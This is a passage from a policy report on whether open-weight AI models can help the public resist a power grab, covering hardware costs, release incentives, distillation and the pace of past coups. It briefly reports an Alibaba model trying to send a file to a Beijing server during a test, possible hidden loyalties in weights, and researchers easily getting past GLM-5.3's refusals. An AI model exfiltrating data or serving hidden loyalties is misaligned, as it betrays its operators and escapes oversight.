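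Anyone who gets weights from a stranger also needs to know that nobody has tampered with them, for instance by adding a hidden loyalty. They can check by computing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the original's. This works only if someone they trust recorded the original's hash before the official copy disappeared.

### Running a model with trillions of parameters

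A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. The memory it needs is roughly

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

which gives a result in bytes. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each they would take up 1.39 TB, but the file is larger because it stores some of them more precisely. A model with one trillion parameters needs 0.5 TB at 4 bits or 1 TB at 8 bits.

Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters to produce each token. It contains 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and selects 16 of them each time. This saves a lot of computation, but it saves no memory because the next token may require different experts.

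The chipmaker AMD (2026) worked out how to fit Kimi K3 on one server with eight of its MI355X chips. Each chip holds 205 gigabytes (GB) of weights, slightly more than an eighth of the total because every chip needs its own copy of some parts. Working memory for a text of a million tokens adds about 15 GB, bringing the total to roughly 221 GB of each chip's 309 GB. AMD tested the server on 1,319 school mathematics problems, but with a much lower limit on text length, and it published no speeds.

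In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the developer recommends at least 64 chips, because the model runs more efficiently on large, closely connected groups of them. 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), a Chinese article whose title compares the cost to two Rolls-Royce Phantoms, gives prices for Nvidia chips in China. The dollar figures below assume seven yuan to the dollar:

| Model | Parameters | Nvidia chips | Cost |
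|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.75 trillion | 8 H200 | 1.88 million yuan ($270,000) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 16 H200 | 3.76 million yuan ($540,000) |
| Kimi K3, as recommended | 2.8 trillion | 64 B200 | 25.6 million yuan ($3.7 million) |

Kimi K3 can run on fewer chips than Moonshot recommends. Eight B200s have 1.54 TB of memory, just too little to hold the weights, but sixteen have almost twice the memory required. At the same price per chip, sixteen would cost about $900,000. Buyers also have to pay for electricity, cooling and staff who can keep the system running.

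Ordinary computers are a poor alternative. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) calculates that just holding the weights would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 GB each, and the connections between them would be far slower than those in a data centre. When DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2025, many people said they were running it at home, but most were using much smaller models that DeepSeek had released alongside it. Moonshot released no small versions of Kimi K3.

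One hobbyist got Kimi K3 working on a home-built server with two gaming graphics cards and a large amount of cheap, slow memory. It produced 3.11 tokens per second, according to *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026). At that speed, a 2,000-token summary of a court ruling takes about 11 minutes, which is tolerable, but an investigation that requires 10 million tokens of output would take about 37 days.

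爱范儿 thinks Kimi K3's release mainly serves cloud companies, firms that sell access to models, and other businesses. A ministry, a university or a large newspaper could probably afford a server for it. Smaller organisations would have to rent or share one, or use a smaller model such as GLM-5.2.

### What a government could still block

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in Tech Policy Press that open models have no "single kill switch". Hugging Face hosts two million of them, many can run on a laptop, and most of the companies that release the best ones are outside Washington's reach. He is right about small models, but a government could do a lot to limit the use of a model as large as Kimi K3 without destroying any copies.

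The US government could order hosting sites to remove the weights, but people would upload them elsewhere, as they did with WizardLM-2. An order to cloud providers would probably achieve more, because few people can run the largest models on their own machines. A handful of American companies control most of the world's AI computing capacity, so the government could cut off much of the computing available for a particular model by forbidding them to run it. Customers might disguise the model or rent computers abroad, but a court that needs help the same day can't count on either.

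Restricting chip sales works more slowly, since it doesn't disable chips that people already own. Governments can also press companies not to rent out chips. Oracle reportedly cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under US pressure, according to a headline on TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). But American restrictions don't cover every suitable chip. Huawei says its own systems can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about the same size as Kimi K3.

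A government could also make it a crime to possess or run certain weights. Criminals and foreign intelligence agencies would ignore such a law, while courts, newspapers and opposition parties would mostly obey it, at least until they concluded that the government had become illegitimate. The law would therefore mainly keep the models from the institutions that might resist a power grab. Those that disobeyed could hide a hard drive containing the weights much more easily than a rack of servers to run them, which would use as much electricity as several homes.

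None of these measures would remove copies from other countries. A foreign government could keep running the model and give exiles access over the internet, although people inside the country would need a connection that the regime hadn't cut. Institutions that want to use open models in an emergency therefore need to have the machines beforehand, preferably in more than one country.

### How a model falls behind without changing

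In the 29 days after its weights were released, Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind the public frontier by Raschka's measure, although the model had not changed. The lag is counted from the date a closed model first reached the same score, so any stored model falls one day further behind each day.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing also fell quickly. Moonshot began offering it through its own service on 23 October, twelve days before releasing the weights. It then scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Opus 5.5, which scored 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later it was 31 points behind the leader on the scale Raschka used, which differs from that index.

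Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 27 July. A copy stored that day and never replaced would have been 195 days behind by 4 November, even though the file had not changed.

Old models can stay useful for years. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, ZXC172's archive of the withdrawn image generator, describes the model as "several major generational upgrades behind", but people have continued to download it in large numbers, presumably because it is still good enough for what they want to make.

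### What users can add themselves

Users can improve a stored model without waiting for its developer. The easiest way is to connect it to tools, such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. Search also lets the model find out about events after its training. Krikorian thinks much of the power in AI is moving to the software around a model, which determines what the model can look up, remember and do. He warns that the leading companies are making their versions of this software hard to leave, so users would need open tools as well as open weights.

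Moonshot's own tests show how much tools can help, and why they may not help in a contest. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very hard academic questions, and *ZeroBench* is a set of difficult questions about images. The models could use tools in general for the first and run Python code for the second:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 with tools | Fable 5 | Fable 5 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
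| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 43.5% | 56.0% | 53.3% | 63.0% |
| *ZeroBench*, five attempts | 23% | 41% | 23% | 46% |

On the academic questions, Kimi K3 with tools beat Fable 5 without them. But the owner of Fable 5 can add tools too, and when both models had tools, Kimi K3 trailed on both tests. On the image questions, the models tied without tools, but Kimi K3 trailed by 5 points when both had them.

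Users can also use more computing power on each task, for example by having the model try repeatedly. If it succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). Repeated attempts work well if the user can easily recognise a correct answer, such as a patch that passes its tests, but they don't help with a step the model can never do. AISI allowed GLM-5.2 up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack on a company network, but it stalled partway through.

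Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, can change the weights. One common way of training the whole model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the weights and the quantities used to adjust them. For Kimi K3 that comes to about 44 TB, or the memory of 144 of AMD's chips. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. These methods can teach a model a country's legal terminology or remove its refusals, but they are unlikely to turn it into a new frontier model.

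More ambitious training can achieve much more. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It scored 61 per cent on Moonshot's test of long coding tasks, up from 56 per cent for Kimi K3, and on the day its weights came out it trailed the frontier by 131 fewer days than the original. But Moonshot used a large amount of computing power to train it by trial and error in hundreds of fields. If developers stopped releasing weights, the public would need a well-funded organisation to do something similar, and even then the leader could keep training larger models from scratch.

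Published weights remain available, but they contain only the skills the model had at release, so users may also have to restore skills that the developer left out. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Defenders could try to teach the model those skills again, but they would need suitable data and enough chips.

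The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how a stored model would fare against the leader's after the last release. If the public's model were 100 points behind and users halved this deficit with tools and fine-tuning, they would win 43 per cent of contests with the leader. If the leader then gained 100 points every six months and the public gained nothing, the public's win rate would fall to 19 per cent after one year and 7 per cent after two.

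The same model could still translate a decree or draft a petition as well as it did when it was released, and more people could run it as chips got cheaper.

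## Who releases the strongest open-weight models and what could stop them

The public can keep up with the leading actor only while someone keeps publishing new weights, which nobody is required to do. A small number of companies do, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Any of these companies could stop if its business strategy or its government's policy changed.

### A short list of companies

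These organisations published many of the best-known open-weight models of 2025 and 2026:

| Releaser | Country | Notable releases | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026), Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Investors, including Alibaba; paid access to its models |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Investors; paid access to its models |
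| DeepSeek | China | R1 (January 2025), V4-Pro (April 2026) | A hedge fund, High-Flyer; paid access to its models |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3 (April 2025), Qwen3.8-Max (weights promised for August 2026) | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Amazon | US | Ergo (December 2026) | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Meta | US | Llama 4 (April 2025), Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Advertising |
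| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Investors; subscriptions |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Chips |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Investors; business customers |

Thinking Machines, an American start-up, and MiniMax and StepFun, two Chinese ones, also publish weights.

Only a few companies release the strongest open-weight models. When Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December, it compared eight open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest on eight benchmarks and Ergo on the other four, three of which were Amazon's own private tests. The comparison left out DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads in hacking, and CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model in a September assessment that Fasano and colleagues quote. Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, so people who want a strong open model for hacking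 now depend largely on Z.ai.

The lead in open-weight models has changed hands before. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 was the first open model to approach the frontier, in 2023. DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, and the open models that have since caught up with leading closed ones were all Chinese. Users have also moved to Chinese open models. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

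### Why companies give weights away

Some companies that release open models make their money from other products that people need to run them. Amazon offers Ergo through its own cloud service and is previewing a much faster version that runs on its own chips (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Nvidia similarly profits from selling chips. Both companies benefit from good open models even if the models themselves earn nothing.

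Moonshot and Z.ai have fewer other products to sell. Publishing weights wins them users and a reputation abroad, but it also lets other companies host their models and undercut them. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service for twelve days before publishing the weights. Its licence for Kimi K2.6 requires any product with over 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently, as Alderson notes in *Open weights are quietly closing up*. Alibaba planned to go further and take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn from its next open model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026).

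China also has political reasons to release open models. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged other countries to support open-source AI and share their work. The blogger peteridah explains in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* that open models appeal to Beijing because they make other countries less dependent on American companies and more dependent on Chinese technology. Francis describes a harsher strategy, in which China gives models away to ruin American developers, who have to recover the cost of training. He admits that this treats China as a single rational actor. Moonshot and Z.ai have ordinary commercial reasons to publish weights, so their releases are weak evidence of such a plan.

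Most of these reasons apply most strongly to a company that is behind. A company with the world's best model can charge a lot for it, so it gives up more by publishing the weights. The incentive to release weights may therefore fade just as an open model gets close enough to the frontier to be useful in contests with the leader.

### Companies that changed course

In 2024, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg presented open models as the way forward. A year later, Meta had delayed the release of its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable systems, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). In 2026, Meta published no weights for its first Muse Spark models.

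On 15 October, Meta released a version of Muse Spark that anyone can download. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the thresholds in Meta's safety framework and received extra safety training because its weights would be open. The licence limits some commercial use. The model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a small newspaper could own the hardware needed to run it.

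Meta released Muse Spark Open as an open-weight model but kept Muse Wonder, a more advanced model it had launched shortly before, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance. Muse Spark Open is well behind the best open models. On an independently run test of office automation, it scored 50 per cent, compared with 73 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 70 for Ergo.

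OpenAI followed the same pattern in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in about five years. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI approved the release partly because the model trailed frontier models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. If every company did the same, their release policies would keep open models behind the frontier.

Alibaba has also moved towards keeping its best models closed and releasing smaller ones. On 3 August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max, its best model at the time, and promised to publish the weights the following week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. On 16 November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights closed. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba promised to release smaller models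 in the series soon.

The public may not have lost much when Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. Alibaba announced that the model had outperformed Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding, but Stan found in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) that the company's own charts were more mixed. On a test of command-line work, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2. The loss would be much greater if Moonshot, which develops Kimi, also withheld its weights.

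Safety and commercial motives are hard to tell apart in these cases, because a company that keeps its best model closed can both monitor its users and charge them. Alibaba removed data that would have made Qwen4-Max better at attacking software, which suggests that safety mattered to the company, but its earlier interest in revenue-sharing suggests that money did too. Whatever the motive, the public cannot download a model that a company keeps closed.

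### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds, saying the model had become better at finding software flaws than planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In Z.ai's results, the model improved most at turning flaws into attacks. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. On ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's models were being tested on when they broke into Hugging Face, it rose from 29 to 105 with a two-hour limit.

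Z.ai had security companies it trusted evaluate GLM-5.3, missed its announced release date, and published the weights on 28 August. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) also lists the protections Z.ai added: a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and further training to make the model refuse malicious tasks.

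Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so people who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring. Fasano and colleagues usually got past the refusals with simple techniques. The delay therefore did little to limit what people could do with the model after its release, though it gave Z.ai's partners two weeks with it before everyone else.

A two-week delay adds little to a lag of several months. But if developers delayed more dangerous models for longer, the public would fall further behind in the skill that worried Z.ai. Other companies want such delays or something stricter. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

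### If Chinese companies stopped

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the public frontier. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Without Chinese models, and with all else equal, the open-weight lag would be 1.9 times as long.

Other measures give different answers:

| Comparison | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Ratio |
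|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on 3 December | 93 days | 177 days | 1.9 |
| Lag on the day each model's weights came out | 64 days | 175 days | 2.7 |
| Lag on 3 December plus a 114-day head start inside the leading company | 207 days | 291 days | 1.4 |
| Points behind the leader on Raschka's index | 31 | 45 | 1.5 |

The leader's advantage in a contest depends more on the last row than on the first. Without Chinese models, that advantage would be about 50% larger, which is a serious increase but less than a doubling.

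The comparison also varies by skill. On Amazon's private test of software work, Ergo scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 59, so Kimi users who had to switch to Ergo would lose nothing on that work. On a public test of scientific work, Ergo scored 21 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 36. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 21 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 13, both far behind the closed model Fable 5.2, which scored 73.

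A sudden end to Chinese releases would not have its full effect at once, because people would keep the copies they had. Suppose the last Chinese weights came out before 3 December 2026 and American open models stayed 177 days behind:

1. Fable 5.1 reached the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1 September 2026.
2. An American open model would reach that level 177 days later, on 25 February 2027.
3. Until then, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be the public's best model, and its lag would grow from 93 days to 177.
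4. After that, American models would hold the lag at 177 days.

The public would have about twelve weeks before it depended entirely on American releases for further progress. In practice, the lag would vary as new models came out, and it might settle at a different level. AI Frontiers attributes the revival of American interest in open models partly to Chinese ones such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Without that competition, American companies might publish less, or they might publish more to win the customers who now use Chinese models.

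### Learning from the leader's models

Followers that rely on distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, would also fall behind if the leader stopped selling its best models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. These six companies include every Chinese company in the list of releasers.

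In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They allege that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese customers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. They also allegedly tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answers alone.

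Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice in talks with the US in July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

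The release dates of Fable 5 and Kimi K3 favour the second view. Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. But Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, only 48 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, and Anthropic suspended access for part of that time. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stages of Kimi K3's training, though those stages can matter a lot.

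Z.ai's progress at hacking is also hard to explain by distillation alone. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at hacking within about five months, even though Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale and sold Fable 5 with reduced hacking abilities. Z.ai could still have learned from other American models.

How much a leader could slow its followers by withdrawing its models depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation. Suppose the followers start 8 points behind, both sides gain 2 points a month, and the leader then cuts off all distillation:

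| Share of followers' progress that came from distillation | Followers' new pace | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points a month | 8 points | 4 months |
| 10% | 1.8 points a month | 10.4 points | 5.2 months |
| 25% | 1.5 points a month | 14 points | 7 months |
| 50% | 1 point a month | 20 points | 10 months |

The lag might grow by a few months over a year if the two people Reuters spoke to are right, and it could more than double if the US official is right.

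A leading company that stopped selling its best models to prevent distillation would lose the income that pays for much of its research. Followers could also distil its closest rivals' models instead, unless the company was far ahead or persuaded those rivals to withdraw theirs too. A government could do more. Francis asks whether the next Anthropic model should be on sale at all if foreign companies can distil anything the public can use. An American president who wanted to weaken the opposition's AI could cite the same concern about China and order every American company to stop selling its best models.

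### Pressure from Washington

The US government has so far put more pressure on Chinese developers than on the people who use their models. In July 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that Chinese firms could face sanctions over distillation. The government also debated banning Chinese open-weight models that summer, but had decided against it by September, according to Mozilla.

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who now works at OpenAI, suggested that the government might choose a "soft ban" instead. As Francis describes it, officials would create enough legal risk and uncertainty that large organisations would avoid foreign open models, even though anyone could still download them. Banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations would mostly comply, but hackers would be unaffected.

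On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees criticised American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash for building on Chinese models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

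Some evidence supports their concern. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported in October that an open Alibaba model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Stan cites this report as one reason for the scrutiny of Alibaba's models. An organisation can block such a transfer by running the model without an internet connection, but it may not be able to tell whether the model has hidden loyalties.

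The chairs' plan would help the public resist by adding more American open models, which would give people a second source of new weights. But a power company or government contractor that had to remove its Chinese models would immediately lose the strongest open ones, and would probably wait longer for an American replacement.

### Beijing's power over its own companies

Beijing can stop Chinese releases more directly. When Xi appealed for openness, he also demanded that AI remain "secure and controllable". Shen reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) that, by July 2026, policy analysts thought tighter rules might be imminent. They expected the government would have to weigh the security risks of models as capable as GLM-5.2 against the benefits of open models to China's technology industry.

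Alderson suggests that the state might instead merge the Chinese developers into one or two large ones, as it did with companies in rail, nuclear power, airlines and telecoms. A merged developer might have enough chips to compete at the frontier, but the public would have fewer independent sources of weights, and one decision could then cut off nearly all of them.

Open models help China most while American companies are ahead, because they draw customers away from those companies. If Chinese developers took the lead, the Chinese government would have less to gain from giving their models away, and it would have the same reasons to protect its best systems as American companies have now.

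### Which leaders each country's releases could check

The value of a release depends partly on whether the leading actor could have prevented it:

| Leading actor | Releases it could stop or slow | Releases likely to continue |
|---|---|---|
| An American company | Its own; other companies' to some extent, by withdrawing the models they learn from | Chinese, European and rival American ones |
| The US government | American ones, by law or pressure; Chinese ones to some extent, through sanctions, chip controls and an end to public access to American models | Chinese and European ones |
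| A Chinese company | Its own | American, European and rival Chinese ones, unless Beijing supports the company |
| The Chinese government | Chinese ones | American and European ones |

Chinese releases are therefore most useful as a check when the leading AI actor is American. The current situation is fortunate in this respect, because the leading companies are American and the best open models are Chinese. An American president could not order Moonshot to stop publishing weights, and the Chinese government might want it to continue.

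Beijing would help only as long as it suited Beijing. A president could also easily portray American judges and journalists who relied on a Chinese model as tools of a foreign power. The judges and journalists could reduce the risk of manipulation by checking one country's model against another's, and they could easily check work such as translation themselves. The risk is greater if they ask the model for strategy, because bad advice can be hard to recognize.

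If the leading AI actor were Chinese, people outside China would have American open models and probably the better closed ones too. Opponents inside China could not count on access to those closed services, so downloaded American weights would be more useful to them. As of 3 December, Ergo had been available for only two days, and the American open models before it were considerably weaker.

If the American and Chinese governments both restricted releases, new weights would have to come mainly from Europe. Mistral Large 4 scored 58 per cent on the office automation test, 15 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is good enough for many threshold tasks, but Mistral would start well behind American and Chinese developers.

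### Ways to keep the weights coming

Public money could support a developer that releases open-weight models without needing to make a profit. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, so other developers could build a successor. But the Swiss model is not among the eight that Amazon compared, and training one strong enough to belong among them would cost far more. The government funding a national model could also withdraw the money, so such a project would be a poor check on that country's own head of state.

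A consortium of several countries would be harder for any one leader to stop, especially if it kept its computers in more than one country. Its members would have to agree on what was safe to publish, and cautious members might delay releases for months. It could still help by publishing a capable model every year or so, since threshold tasks, which require only a certain level of capability, don't need the newest model.

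Companies could also commit to publishing their weights after a delay. If a leading closed developer published each model's weights 180 days after putting the model on sale, the weights available to the public would trail that developer's products by roughly as much as Ergo trails the frontier today. This would protect the public against a sudden end to Chinese releases. The developer could still sell each model exclusively for six months, and defenders would have that long to repair the flaws the model could find.

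Voluntary promises are a weak guarantee that developers will keep releasing their weights. Meta closed its next generation of models despite Zuckerberg's 2024 essay supporting open release, and Z.ai missed its own release date for GLM-5.3. A government could instead make release a condition of a subsidy or contract. A developer could also deposit an encrypted copy of the weights with trustees abroad, who would publish the weights on a fixed date even if the developer or its government objected.

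Any such commitment would need an exception for models that could help someone make a pandemic weapon. AI Frontiers proposes that developers get outside evaluations before a release and share the results with bodies such as CAISI and AISI. Under its proposal, the law would still permit open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. A leader that controlled the evaluators could use the exception to block every model its opponents might want, so evaluators in several countries would need the power to clear a model for release.

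## How quickly power has been seized in the past

New open-weight models can help people resist a power grab only if they are released before it is over. Soldiers can take over a capital in a night, whereas an elected leader may spend years removing the limits on his power. Open models have recently taken three or four months to catch up with the public frontier. That is far too slow to affect an overnight coup, but it could be fast enough when a leader takes years.

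### How officers choose sides

About half of all coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 attempts in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. They count an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. An updated version of their data has 491 attempts and 245 successes, according to *Coups and regimes*. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 conspiracies. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion* reports a higher success rate in Africa recently, with 11 successes and five failures since 2020.

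These success rates are a poor guide to what the leading AI actor could do. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by people inside the state to remove its chief executive. They therefore exclude 52 "self-coups", in which leaders already in office seized more power, and would also exclude an attempt by a company.

Research on how coups unfold is more useful. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a civil war, so they support whoever they expect other officers to support. Singh rejects the idea that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election,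 which the more popular side wins.

A small force can win if it looks unstoppable. Richard Ngo's review *Power Lies Trembling* (2025) describes how the soldier Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed men. The government had made itself look weak by broadcasting warnings about him and begging people not to cooperate.

Ngo explains such cascades with threshold models. Suppose an army has ten commanders, and each will join a coup once enough others have. The first will act alone. The second and third each need two others to join, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first commander joins, and the coup fails. But suppose the plotters announce on the radio that five commanders have joined, and everyone believes them. The first six now join, since none of them needs more than five others. The seventh then has the six he needs, and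 soon all ten have joined.

An opponent who exposed the lie before anyone moved would stop the coup. Exposing it an hour later would be too late, because by then more than five commanders really would have joined. Existing open-weight models could help by comparing reports from different bases or checking whether a recording is genuine, but someone would need to have them running before the coup began.

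The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how much beliefs about soldiers' loyalty matter. The officials trying to remove Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance from the Russian parliament. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Yeltsin's side spread the idea that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, cancelled their assault on the parliament, and gave up after three days.

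In July 2016, Turkish plotters seized a television station, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach thinks Singh underestimates civilians, and notes that seven of the eight coups Singh studied in detail were in Ghana. Singh explains in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that plotters have to shut down the stations they aren't using. Under either explanation, the Turkish government needed a working phone and a broadcaster more than sophisticated analysis.

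### South Korea: six hours

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. His decree banned the National Assembly and political parties from operating. Police blocked the Assembly's entrances. Soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get in. Yoon told commanders to break down the doors and drag people out before enough members gathered to vote, according to the Constitutional Court's judgment, reproduced in Korean TOPIK's *South Korea's Court Impeaches President Yoon Seok-yeol* (2025).

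Some members climbed over the walls. Lee Jae Myung, the opposition leader, livestreamed his arrival and asked citizens to come to the building. At 01:02, 190 of the 300 members voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law, and Yoon lifted it at about 04:30.

The court credited the speed of the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. The members already knew the constitution allowed them to end martial law. They had to get enough members into the chamber before the soldiers could clear it, and better AI would have helped little with that.

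An open-weight model might have helped more in the following months, when it could have searched testimony and documents for the Constitutional Court. The court examined 16 witnesses and removed Yoon from office 111 days after it received the case (Hong, 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). Another court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026, finding that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly "for a considerable period" (JURIST, 2026, *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison*).

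### Germany and Peru: weeks and months

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet with few other Nazis. On 27 February, fire destroyed much of the parliament building. The next day, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and police arrested thousands of Communists. The Nazis won 44 per cent of the vote in an election on 5 March. On 23 March, 52 days after Hitler's appointment and with stormtroopers in the hall, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself.

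The Act needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94. The government had kept all 81 Communist members away, along with some Social Democrats. But the Act would have passed even if every absent member had attended and voted against it, because 444 votes were 69 per cent of the full membership of 647. It would have fallen well short in a full parliament if the Catholic Centre Party, which had over 70 seats, had also voted against it.

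The Centre's leaders accepted Hitler's assurances about the Church and the constitution, which he promised to confirm in a letter that never came. Many members also feared what would happen if they voted against the Enabling Act. Some had already warned the party not to trust Hitler, as a good analyst could have done. The Act passed more because of fear and wishful thinking than because of a lack of information.

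In Peru, President Alberto Fujimori announced on 5 April 1992 that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. The army supported him and detained politicians and journalists. Members of Congress met elsewhere and swore in a vice-president to replace him, but the army ignored them. After years of economic crisis and guerrilla war, most Peruvians approved of Fujimori's actions, so better information would probably not have turned them against him that month.

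Foreign governments put pressure on Fujimori, and he agreed to hold elections for a new Congress. His supporters won a majority on 22 November 1992, seven and a half months after he dissolved the old one. In September 2000, a television channel showed a leaked video of his intelligence chief paying an opposition congressman to change sides. The video contributed to Fujimori's removal by Congress that November. Nobody needed advanced analysis to understand it, but someone had to leak it and a broadcaster had to be willing to show it.

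### Hungary and Venezuela: years

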